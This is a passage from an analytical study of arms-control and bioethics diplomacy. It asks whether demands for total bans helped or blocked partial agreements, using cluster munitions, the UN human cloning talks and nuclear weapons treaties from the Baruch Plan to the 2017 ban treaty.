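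Dozens of governments refused to accept any exemption, which probably helped the negotiators argue for a very narrow one. This was closer to bargaining from a high opening demand than anything in the landmine talks, and it worked partly because the reluctant governments had already committed to some kind of ban.

Erickson regards the definition as a concession needed to reach agreement, because it let governments with advanced industries replace what they gave up with smarter munitions. France fits this account well. An internal French review had found most of its cluster munitions to be of limited use and named BONUS as a partial substitute. The account does less to explain why nearly 60 delegations in a row spoke against the phase-out period that Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland proposed, which would have made giving up the weapons easier without weakening the ban in the long run. The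 treaty forbids use from the day it binds a state but allows eight years to destroy stocks, twice as long as the Mine Ban Treaty does.

### Fighting beside states outside the ban

The draft treaty forbade members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibited. The Mine Ban Treaty contains nearly the same words, and Norway saw no particular reason to worry. Other allies of the United States feared that their soldiers could be prosecuted if they relied in battle on American aircraft or artillery that fired cluster munitions. On 21 May Stephen Mull, a State Department official, told journalists that the draft would prevent American warships from joining treaty members even in disaster relief, because most American units had cluster munitions in their inventory.

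Britain also had to consider the US bases on its territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, where the United States probably stored cluster munitions. The British delegation wanted the treaty to say that members could host foreign forces that had these weapons, and Italy and Japan had similar concerns. Many of the stricter states saw this as an exception made for the United States. Christine Schraner Burgener, the Swiss diplomat who led the consultations on this issue, mostly held them in a small group, which annoyed those left out.

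The result was Article 21, which requires members to urge other states to join and to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Its third paragraph provides that, despite the treaty's prohibitions, members "may engage in military cooperation and operations" with states that might do what the treaty forbids. Under the fourth paragraph, a member still may not use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of weapon. A British officer could therefore take part in an operation where American aircraft dropped cluster bombs, but could not expressly request them if the choice of weapon was the officer's alone.

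The coalition called the article the "only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text". It objected partly to the word "notwithstanding", which suggests that permission to cooperate overrides the ban. The campaigners wanted "without prejudice to", which would have put the ban first. They also wanted the paragraph to qualify only the clause on assistance. On the last day of negotiations they asked the Irish chairman, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, for these changes, with the heads of the Canadian and British delegations in the room. The Canadian called the existing text a red line, and O'Ceallaigh refused to reopen it because he feared losing agreement on the whole package.

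Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who had led for the coalition on the subject, thought the process had been manipulated. But he expected the article to make no humanitarian difference, because no member would knowingly help anyone use the weapon. Later evidence suggests this was a little optimistic. UnHerd (2023) reports that Britain was a driving force behind clauses that let members train allied armies in using cluster munitions and give them logistical support. In 2021, a British military directive on such assistance came to light by mistake after an independent researcher made freedom of information requests. The directive shows that at least one government planned for the case Goose thought would never arise, but not that British forces ever gave the help.

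The ban is therefore total for a member's own weapons that fall within its definition, but it restricts what a member does alongside an ally less than the landmine ban, which has no such article.

### Britain changes its position

When Britain went to Dublin, it had already given up two types of cluster bomb that had no self-destruct device, but it wanted to keep the M-85 and M-73. The defence secretary, Des Browne, had defended the M-85 to campaigners and members of parliament at a breakfast in January 2008. They also left thinking that the government wanted to join the treaty. In November 2007, Prime Minister Gordon Brown had promised to work for a ban on cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, and British groups kept quoting this promise.

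Campaigners added to the pressure just before the conference. A poll of nearly 2,000 adults found that almost 80 per cent thought Britain should support a treaty banning the weapon. On 19 May, the opening day, *The Times* printed a letter from several retired generals, including Michael Rose and Rupert Smith, asking the government to give up its remaining stocks. The letter was the idea of Simon Conway of Landmine Action, a former army officer. It made it harder to argue that soldiers needed weapons that some of the country's best-known commanders thought they could do without.

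On 21 May Downing Street announced that Brown had told the negotiators to "work intensively" for a ban and had asked the Ministry of Defence to assess the remaining munitions. By the next day MacKay had a definition that plainly covered both munitions. Late on 27 May *The Guardian* reported that the government was preparing to scrap its whole arsenal, and on 28 May Brown confirmed that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in service. In the same hours its delegation stopped insisting on language about foreign bases.

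Britain then made one more concession. Lebanon threatened to reject the treaty unless it "strongly" encouraged past users to help clear the bomblets they had left in other members' territory. The British objected to the word as poor drafting. O'Ceallaigh, who had just told the campaigners that he would change nothing, asked the British to accept it, and they agreed within two minutes.

According to UNIDIR's history, the real decision came around 21 May, and the British delegation spent the next week getting the best terms it could. This is an inference by an author outside the British government who admired the process, but the speed with which Britain dropped its last demands supports it. Domestic politics may have mattered as much as the generals. Labour was about to lose a by-election badly, and the government could either claim a humanitarian success or explain to the public why it had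 walked out. Still, the defence ministry wanted to keep the weapon in service and lost the argument, and the demand for limits in the CCW had never brought Britain to that point.

The conference adopted the treaty on 30 May 2008. That December, 94 states signed it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Erickson's figure of 107 original signatories seems to be the number of states that adopted the text in Dublin. The treaty took effect on 1 August 2010.

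### The protocol that failed in 2011

The possessor states outside the ban went on negotiating in the CCW, and by November 2011 they had a draft Protocol VI, whose main terms differed sharply from the treaty's:

| | Convention of 2008 | Draft protocol of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions made before 1980 | Banned if they meet the definition | Banned |
| Newer munitions | Banned unless they pass all five tests | Legal with one safeguard, or a failure rate below 1 per cent |
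| Phase-out period before the rules on use apply | None | Up to twelve years for newer munitions |
| How states decided | By majority if necessary | By consensus |

Campaigners objected most to the word "or", which would have let a weapon qualify with a safeguard alone. The M-85 has a self-destruct device, so on its face it would have qualified, although close to one in ten had failed in Lebanon. Governments that had just agreed to scrap such weapons would have been signing a treaty that treated them as lawful.

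This is the best evidence in any of the weapons cases that the demand for a total ban crowded out a weaker agreement. A complete draft existed, the United States wanted it adopted, and the coalition urged delegates to reject it. The CCW's consensus rule had protected armies from bans for three decades. It now allowed a few of the ban's supporters to block limits, even if other CCW members that had signed or joined the ban did not oppose the draft.

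China, India, Pakistan and Russia might never have ratified the protocol, but they had accepted similar limits before. All four had joined the CCW's 1996 landmine rules while refusing to join the Mine Ban Treaty.

The ban may also have produced the offer that its supporters then turned down. In November 2006, CCW members could not agree even to begin negotiating a binding agreement on cluster munitions. Five years later, with a ban in force under a separate treaty, the United States was urging them to adopt one. Some of the change came from inside the United States, where a 2007 law already barred exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent. Even so, the reluctant governments offered more after the demand for a ban than before it, which is what a high opening demand is supposed to achieve. The coalition rejected the offer because it had never meant its demand for a ban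 as a bargaining position.

How much the world lost without the protocol depends first on how many weapons it would have covered. Petrova reports that members of the ban have destroyed 178.5 million bomblets, 99 per cent of what they declared. If that was 10 to 15 per cent of the world total, as the disputed American estimate implies, the total was between about 1.2 and 1.8 billion. The old American munitions that the draft would have outlawed held just over 100 million bomblets, or some 6 to 8 per cent of that total. The ban has therefore already removed more than the protocol would have taken from the United States. The strongest point in the protocol's favour is what it would have removed from Russia and China, but that amount is unknown.

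Destroying the old American stock would have saved few people, because the United States has used cluster munitions only once since 2003, in Yemen in 2009, and armies would soon have had to retire munitions of that age anyway. The stronger case for the protocol concerns Russia. In 2022 cluster munition attacks killed or injured a recorded 987 people, 890 of them in Ukraine. But even if the protocol had taken effect in 2012, a full twelve-year phase-out would have lasted until 2024, and in the meantime Russia could lawfully have fired anything made since 1980. The protocol's defeat led to deaths in those attacks only where Russia used older munitions that it would otherwise have given up.

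The opponents feared that approving the newer weapons would encourage their use. Nobody can test this, but Washington took more than a year to approve sending cluster munitions to Ukraine and then defended the decision as exceptional. It would have had less need for that defense if a treaty had called the weapons lawful. On the available evidence, the ban's supporters blocked a weaker agreement that was within reach, but it was weak enough that blocking it probably led to few additional deaths in what would have been its first decade. The loss would grow with time, because the stricter rules on newer munitions would have applied to every country that had joined once the phase-out ended.

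## Human cloning: a total ban against a narrower one

The UN talks on human cloning, which ran from 2001 to 2005, are the strongest evidence that a demand for a total ban can prevent a partial one. The governments that demanded a total ban stopped a weaker agreement but never won a treaty of their own. Supporters of the cluster munitions ban, by contrast, already had their treaty when they helped to defeat a weaker one in 2011.

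To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg cell, which holds nearly all the cell's genes, with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. If the egg starts to divide, it can become an embryo. Reproductive cloning and research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, both begin with these steps. In reproductive cloning, scientists then implant the embryo in a womb so that it can grow into a baby, which is how they produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. In research cloning, they instead extract stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. They hope to use these cells to grow tissue that a patient's body will not reject.

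### The proposal to ban cloned babies

In 2001 a few scientists, including the Italian embryologist Severino Antinori, announced plans to clone a human being. That May a German diplomat, Joachim Schemel, suggested to his foreign minister that the UN prohibit it. The fullest account of what followed is Tober's doctoral thesis, *Towards an International Convention Against Human Reproductive Cloning* (2006). Tober sat in on the talks with the German delegation and used its internal reports, so the thesis is well informed but sympathetic to the German side.

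Germany and France, which led the effort together, both banned every kind of cloning at home. But they proposed a partial ban because they believed that all governments opposed reproductive cloning, while a treaty on embryo research was out of reach. They wanted to act quickly, before someone cloned a baby, and to have nearly every country join so that no state could become a "cloning haven".

In December 2001 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to take up human cloning, and Tober counts 47 states that co-sponsored the resolution. In *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (2006), Arsanjani, a lawyer in the UN's legal office, lists ten sponsors that later opposed the narrow approach, including Italy, Portugal and Spain. Tober's list also includes Costa Rica, which later led the campaign for a total ban.

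Before drafting a treaty, governments had to agree on a mandate, a resolution setting out what the treaty would cover. They spent three years on this without reaching agreement. The Assembly's legal committee could decide by majority vote, but it traditionally worked by consensus.

### A rival text

When the talks opened in February 2002, the United States, Spain and the Holy See, which takes part in UN meetings without a vote, called for a ban on all human cloning. This surprised the French and the Germans, who had thought the United States wanted no treaty until it had settled its own law.

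Germany and France tried several times to meet the objection. They offered to start talks on research cloning as soon as the first treaty was finished. Their draft mandate of October 2002 specified that the ban would not imply "the endorsement of any other form of cloning", and it left states free to keep stricter laws. German diplomats also suggested negotiating two treaties at once, or a single treaty with clauses that states could opt into or out of. The United States rejected both ideas outright.

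On 27 September 2002 the United States, Spain and the Philippines submitted a rival mandate without warning. It called for a treaty against all human cloning and declared that, in the meantime, states should not permit any research aimed at human cloning. Costa Rica became the main sponsor the next year and sent the UN a complete draft treaty.

The mood was poor by then. C-Fam's *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*, a report by a group that lobbies the UN against abortion, cites a delegate who heard the French representative say that raising the subject had been a mistake. This account is second-hand and comes from an opponent, but it fits Tober's description of the meetings as tense and sometimes hostile.

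In November the United States was pushing for a vote, and about 45 governments that supported the partial ban discussed whether to accept one. They thought they could win, but not by an impressive margin. The rival text would also have come up first because its sponsors had submitted it first, and many states would have hesitated to vote against the United States. Only Japan and Hungary wanted a decision whatever the consequences. The others thought that a treaty about human dignity needed near-universal support and agreed to put off the talks until autumn 2003.

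### The case for banning both kinds

Supporters of a total ban had a serious moral argument. They believed that a cloned embryo is already a human life, and that research cloning therefore creates a life in order to destroy it. They said that a treaty allowing scientists to make cloned embryos but forbidding anyone to implant them would require the embryos to be killed. The American delegate added that such a law would make it a crime to try to save them.

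The practical argument for a total ban was that a partial one would be very hard to enforce. Once laboratories and fertility clinics held cloned embryos, inspectors could hardly stop someone from implanting one. Campaigners made a similar case for banning landmines outright. Costa Rica also warned that cloning research would help scientists perfect the technique, and that they would pay women in poor countries to take the risks of donating eggs. The Americans thought adult stem cells might make cloned embryos unnecessary.

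Advocates of the partial ban answered that fertility clinics already create more embryos than they implant, and that governments regulate this instead of forbidding it. They also asked why a treaty should protect cloned embryos when many of the same governments allowed abortion and the destruction of spare embryos from fertility treatment. Britain answered the point about eggs by saying that a shared stem cell bank would keep the number needed small.

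Costa Rica also argued that the UN had adopted universal human rights standards without waiting for every country's practice to match them, so differences over embryos were no reason to leave the matter to national law. This is a fair argument, but it works better for a declaration of principle than for a treaty, which binds only the states that join.

By Tober's lists, the total ban had 37 sponsors in 2002, 56 in 2003 and 60 in 2004, while the rival texts had 22 each year. The gap partly reflects American influence, since some governments that preferred the partial ban avoided sponsoring it for fear of angering Washington.

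### Why both sides hardened

Germany's parliament objected to its government's position. German law on embryo research was among the strictest in the world, largely because of what doctors had done under the Nazis. According to *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group, Greens, Christian Democrats and many Social Democrats disliked Germany promoting a treaty that seemed to tolerate research cloning elsewhere. On 20 February 2003 the Bundestag instructed the government to seek "as far as possible a comprehensive ban" that as many countries as possible could accept. These two aims conflicted, and Germany and France gave up the lead.

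Belgium took their place that autumn with a text that would have obliged every member to ban reproductive cloning, with no reservations. For other forms of cloning, each state would have had to adopt a ban, a moratorium or national regulation. Belgium's delegate said the text passed no judgement on research cloning and any member could still forbid it, so the Center for Genetics and Society overstates the case when it describes the text as a move to "explicitly affirm" such research. But the text did make regulated research cloning one of the ways to comply with the treaty. Governments that regarded the research as killing saw this as approval, much as supporters of the ban on cluster munitions saw the 2011 protocol on those weapons.

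Countries that wanted to allow research cloning became firmer too. Britain's delegate told the committee in October 2003 that it would be "indefensible" to stop the research and deny millions of people the chance of new treatments. A worldwide network of science academies had written to the committee's chairman in September, and the Center for Genetics and Society reports that scientists were now lobbying for research cloning as a matter of scientific freedom.

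American politics made compromise even harder. Arsanjani notes that people associated the total ban with the Republican Party and that stem cell research was becoming an election issue, so the administration had less room to soften its position. Tober, who was on the other side, suspects that Washington would have been content with no treaty at all. This is only an inference, but there is some evidence for it. In 2003 the United States and Costa Rica kept any mention of the informal compromise talks out of the official report.

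### One vote in November 2003

On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the 57 members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone discussion of human cloning until 2005. Governments with very different views supported the motion. Britain, China and Singapore wanted to protect their research, while Germany and France feared a negotiation in which delegates would fight over its purpose. Many others were undecided. Opponents of postponement believed they had the votes to open talks on a total ban, and that more countries would join them once the talks began.

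Nobody can be sure they were right, because the committee never voted on either text. Before the meeting, Tober estimated that about 70 states favoured the total ban, 25 favoured the partial one and 60 wanted some kind of consensus. The sponsors of Belgium's text privately accepted that it would lose.

Tober describes a crowded room with television cameras running and some decisive voters absent because of "diplomatic illness". When the chairman reminded delegates to vote according to conscience, many of them laughed. The count stood at 81 to 78 until Venezuela changed its vote, and the motion to postpone passed by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions. In December the full Assembly cut the postponement to one year.

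If one more state had opposed the motion, the committee might well have ordered work on a treaty banning all cloning. But in December Britain told the Assembly that it would neither help draft such a treaty nor join it. Other countries with similar research would probably have stayed out too. Austria, which banned all cloning at home, had warned that a treaty would add nothing if only countries with such bans joined it.

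### A declaration that each side could read its own way

By late 2004 neither side was confident of a majority, and the Islamic countries proposed a non-binding declaration instead. In February 2005 Belgium proposed that the declaration call plainly for a ban on reproductive cloning, and on other forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". The committee rejected this by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions, even though almost every government claimed to want a ban on reproductive cloning. Belgium won only a reference to it in the preamble.

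The final text calls on states to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. When China asked about the wording, the chairman explained that "inasmuch" did not mean "because". A government could therefore decide that research cloning was compatible with human dignity and continue to allow it. South Africa read the text that way, while the American delegate took it as a call to ban every form. Britain voted against it because others might read it as the Americans did.

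The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Center for Genetics and Society gives 87 votes in favour, but the United Nations record, which lists the states by name, has 84. Seven more states later said they had meant to vote in favour, but even 91 votes would have been less than half of the UN's 191 members.

Some countries' votes did not match their own laws. Canada and Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning but voted against the declaration in committee, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Canada feared that a divided vote would entrench the differences, and Norway saw no merit in a non-binding text. Germany and France, which had started the process together, voted on opposite sides.

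C-Fam celebrated a "historic pro-life victory" in *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms*, and Costa Rica's ambassador spoke of the declaration's "undeniable moral and political authority". Countries including Britain, China and Japan announced that the declaration would not change their policies on research cloning.

### What the demand cost

The demand for a total ban won sponsors, but it did not persuade countries that permitted research cloning to ban it. Some governments moved the other way. Spain stopped backing a total ban after a change of government, and France, whose parliament had loosened its rules on embryo research in 2004, joined Belgium in backing a narrower one. The demand also split governments that agreed on banning reproductive cloning, and they voted down each other's texts.

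The case that the demand for a total ban crowded out a partial one is stronger for human cloning than for any of the weapons. China and Japan sponsored the partial ban, and Britain and Singapore supported it, so the countries whose laboratories mattered most outside the United States were willing to be bound. Opponents of the partial ban also wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but they refused every version of the narrower text because it did not ban all human cloning.

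The United States might have blocked a partial ban even if nobody had proposed a total one, since it had earlier been reluctant to have any treaty. Tober thinks that Costa Rica, Italy and the Holy See would have accepted the partial ban if Washington had. That is plausible, because a Vatican representative had said privately that no result would be the worst result. But in the end the Holy See held to its principles.

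Supporters of the partial ban could also have gone ahead without their opponents, as Canada and its allies did with landmines when the consensus forum failed to produce a ban. Germany and France never called a conference of willing states on cloning, because they wanted a treaty that nearly everyone would join. The 45 or so governments that met in November 2002 included Britain, China, Japan and Singapore, and a treaty among them would have covered much of the relevant research. The demand for a total ban could block the partial ban only because the partial ban's supporters gave so much weight to universal agreement.

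The loss of the treaty has probably done little harm so far. In 2003 delegates discussed reports that cloned babies had been born, but nobody has confirmed such a birth. Tober doubts that the treaty was badly needed, because the few countries with the necessary expertise had banned reproductive cloning or were about to. A treaty would matter most if the technique became safe enough to tempt respectable doctors, especially in countries with no law of their own.

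### The same quarrel in Congress, Europe and UNESCO

The US Congress had a similar dispute at the same time. The House of Representatives passed a bill to ban both kinds of cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, while senators who wanted to protect research backed a rival bill that banned only reproductive cloning. Neither became law. Tober found that nobody in the American debate disputed that a law against reproductive cloning was needed, yet the country had no explicit federal ban, only a weak administrative restriction. Some states passed their own laws, including California, which banned only reproductive cloning in 2002. The UN's habit of consensus cannot explain the failure in Congress, although the Senate's rules also let a minority block a bill.

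European governments had agreed on a partial ban before the UN talks began. In 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a protocol that bans any attempt to create "a human being genetically identical to another human being". It lets each country define "human being", and so decide whether the term covers an early embryo. Negotiators finished the protocol in about a year, whereas the broader biomedicine convention it supplements took seven.

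Spain, Italy and Portugal signed the protocol and later rejected a partial ban at the UN. Tober takes their signatures as a sign that they could have accepted such a ban. The signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the protocol's parent convention already forbids creating human embryos for research. Together, the two texts came close to the total ban that these governments wanted.

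The protocol also shows that a partial ban can struggle to attract members. Germany found it too weak because it did not forbid all research on embryos, and Britain found it too restrictive. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017), a study of later efforts at UNESCO, reports that only 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it by 2017.

UNESCO reopened the question of a treaty on human cloning in 2008. A working group of its bioethics committee recommended a treaty against reproductive cloning that year, only more dialogue in 2009, and a binding rule again in 2010. The group's 2011 draft statement left research cloning to national law, as France and Germany had originally proposed. By then Germany thought a treaty premature, and one committee member asked why, since it had thought one timely in 2001. The US delegation did not understand why the idea had been revived.

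The committee did not adopt the statement. Some members now doubted one of the main ethical arguments against reproductive cloning itself, while others saw no point in continuing without agreement between governments. The chairman refused to hold a vote because the committee had always worked by consensus. The chairman also believed that governments would never agree because of their differences over the status of the embryo. So the agreement that Germany and France had hoped to use in 2001 was weaker ten years later, even though nobody at UNESCO was pressing a rival text for a total ban. In 2015 the committee again called for a ban on reproductive cloning, and government representatives welcomed its recommendations, but Langlois found no practical progress by 2017.

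No worldwide treaty yet bans cloning a human being. UNESCO's 1997 declaration condemns the practice but is not binding, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids it only where EU law applies. The real restrictions are national laws, which many countries have. Most of these laws refer to moving a nucleus into an egg, so Langlois warns that they may not cover newer ways of making a clone.

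## Nuclear weapons: partial measures and a ban without the armed states

Governments first debated a total ban on nuclear weapons in 1946, when only the United States had any. No country that holds nuclear weapons has joined a treaty banning them outright. But the nuclear powers have accepted narrower measures. One of these, the removal of a whole class of missiles, began as a demand that many experts thought the Soviet Union would never meet.

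### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945 Stalin agreed that the new United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. The American proposal to the commission grew out of a report by consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants doubted inspectors alone could prevent cheating. They wanted a UN authority to own all the raw materials for bombs and run every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

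President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan, and Baruch made it harsher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its uranium reserves and of its scientific progress. The plan required it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to go ahead.

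Five days after Baruch spoke on 14 June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a total ban. Every state would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would remain. Both countries were proposing a world without national nuclear arsenals, but they disagreed about what should come first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans insisted on international control before they gave anything up, while the Soviets wanted the ban before serious negotiations.

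The commission backed Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet support the plan failed, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 it and the United States had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

The dispute over the veto is the best evidence that Baruch asked for too much. Critics such as Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, thought his demand to end the veto on punishing violators was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other members could respond as they liked despite a UN veto. But Baruch had told the American public that the demand was essential, which left him little room to drop it.

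A more modest plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because their army in Europe was shrinking. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan.

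Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans had attacked the proposed Soviet ban for including no controls. This looks more like an answer to criticism than a change of plan, since work on the bomb continued. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb.

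Neither demand seems to have prevented a weaker agreement, because there was no text that both Truman and Stalin would have accepted. Most historians think the Soviet government offered its ban as propaganda, and one has said the same of Baruch's plan. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study, calls the American offer "an early, serious attempt". Whichever view is right about the Americans, the Soviet proposal shows that a government can safely call for a total ban if it is sure that others will refuse.

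### Stopping some nuclear tests

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and campaigns against tests grew in many countries over the next few years. Fallout frightened people far from any battlefield because radioactive strontium from the explosions was turning up in milk and children's teeth. Most campaigners wanted governments to stop all tests, which would have completely banned one activity but left nuclear weapons themselves legal.

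The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete test ban in Geneva in October 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. Verification was the main obstacle. Other countries could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but a small underground one could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as spying.

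The two sides disagreed mainly about how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet territory. The Americans first wanted about 20 and had come down to seven by early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. He believed that American officials had told his diplomats this would be enough, and he felt cheated when President Kennedy asked for more. The gap was small, but the two sides also had not settled how large an area inspectors could search, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban even with seven inspections.

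In April 1959 President Eisenhower proposed a partial ban that would stop only tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev refused and held out for a ban on all tests. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the next month exploded the largest bomb ever built, with a force of about 50 megatons. The United States and Britain offered a partial ban again in August 1962, and Khrushchev refused again. Governments carried out 178 tests that year, more than in any other.

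Khrushchev changed his mind in July 1963, and the three governments settled the text in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests, the only kind that required them.

For four years, a demand for a complete ban blocked a partial one, though the demand came from a government rather than from campaigners. The delay may have allowed the huge atmospheric tests of 1961 and 1962, but it is doubtful that a treaty signed in 1959 would have prevented them. A government that had abandoned its own moratorium during a crisis over Berlin might also have abandoned a treaty.

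Many supporters of a complete ban later worried about the opposite effect, that the partial treaty had relieved the pressure to stop all testing. The approximate number of tests before and after it was signed gives some support to this view:

| | Before August 1963 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 330 | 700 |
| Soviet Union | 220 | 490 |
| All countries | 580 | 1,470 |

The treaty took testing out of public view. Fallout declined, and the campaigns in Britain and the United States shrank. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the treaty on condition that the United States keep up a large programme of underground tests, and Kennedy agreed. Some of the 700 later American tests were part of the deal that got the treaty through the Senate.

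The movement also weakened because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended without war and the Vietnam War soon took up many activists' time. Even at their strongest, the campaigns had not resolved the disagreement over inspections. So the partial treaty probably did reduce the pressure for a complete ban, but it is hard to argue that it prevented one that was within reach in 1963. The treaty also ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that had done almost all of it. France, which refused to sign, tested in the air until 1974, and China until 1980.

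The three governments promised in the treaty's preamble to keep seeking an end to all tests "for all time", but they took 33 years to agree on a complete ban. In 1991 other members tried to amend the treaty to ban all tests, but any of the three original parties could block an amendment, and the United States and Britain opposed this one.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, the consensus forum in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can still block it. Several have not ratified it, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999.

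Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons between 1996 and 2025. Together they carried out about ten tests, fewer than the world's governments did in an average month of 1962. The treaty does not fully explain this restraint, since Russia had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. By June 2026 the restraint looked less secure. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States was accusing China of having secretly tested in 2020.

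### The zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any city in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to install 572 American missiles there starting in 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime on limiting both sides' weapons. The plan set off some of the largest protests in European history. About a quarter of a million people marched in Bonn in October 1981.

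The next month President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its missiles of this kind. Many thought this proposal, known as the zero option, was unnegotiable. Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought it absurd to expect Moscow to destroy existing missiles in exchange for missiles that NATO had not yet installed. Critics suspected that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had argued for the proposal, liked it because the Soviets would refuse.

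In July 1982, during a walk in the woods near Geneva, the two negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise that would have left each side with 75 launchers in Europe. Perle opposed it, and Washington turned it down. Moscow rejected it too, so the episode is not a good example of a demand for zero crowding out a limit.

The American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In February 1987 he stopped making an agreement on the missiles depend on settling a dispute over missile defence, and in July he accepted a worldwide limit of zero. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds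 of them Soviet.

A total ban turned out to be easier to verify than a limit. If a treaty allows 75 launchers, inspectors have to count them and estimate how many more are hidden, whereas under a ban a single missile proves a violation. In the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory that Khrushchev had resisted, and American negotiators dropped some of their more intrusive demands once the two sides had agreed to ban the missiles worldwide. The United States still withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

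Admirers of Reagan argue that the Soviets gave up their missiles because NATO had installed its own. The deployment explains what Moscow gained from zero missiles on both sides, but American missiles had been in Europe for more than three years before Gorbachev agreed to it. The change of Soviet leader explains the timing better. Peace campaigners argue that they had made zero the only result European voters would welcome. This may be true of the Western offer, but the campaigners had set out to stop the deployment, and they failed.

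The zero option is the clearest case in nuclear history of a government demanding something that seemed impossible and getting all of it. Its success depended on a willing partner and on having missiles to trade.

### A treaty without the armed states

Campaigners for a total ban on nuclear weapons had nothing to trade. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in 2007 and modeled itself on the landmine campaign. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, and in December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to negotiate a ban. The talks were open to all UN members and could end in a vote, so no government had a veto. All the nuclear-armed countries and nearly all their allies stayed away.

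On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, make, hold, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. It took effect in January 2021. By November 2026 it had 75 states parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report. Together they are just over half of the world's countries.

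None of the 122 governments that voted for the treaty had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's. The members' share of the harm in the earlier formula for a ban without the main users is therefore zero, so the treaty can reduce the number of warheads only by changing what countries outside it do.

CSIS notes that campaigners meant the landmine and cluster munition treaties to get rid of the weapons directly, but meant the nuclear ban as a first step towards a later treaty on elimination. In the meantime, ICAN hopes to stigmatise owning nuclear weapons. It tries to persuade voters, banks that invest in the manufacturers, and above all the governments of countries that depend on American protection. ICAN's theory is that keeping an arsenal would become harder if those allies refused to host the weapons or take part in plans to use them. An armed state could join the treaty before disarming,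 and the members have agreed to allow it up to ten years to destroy its weapons.

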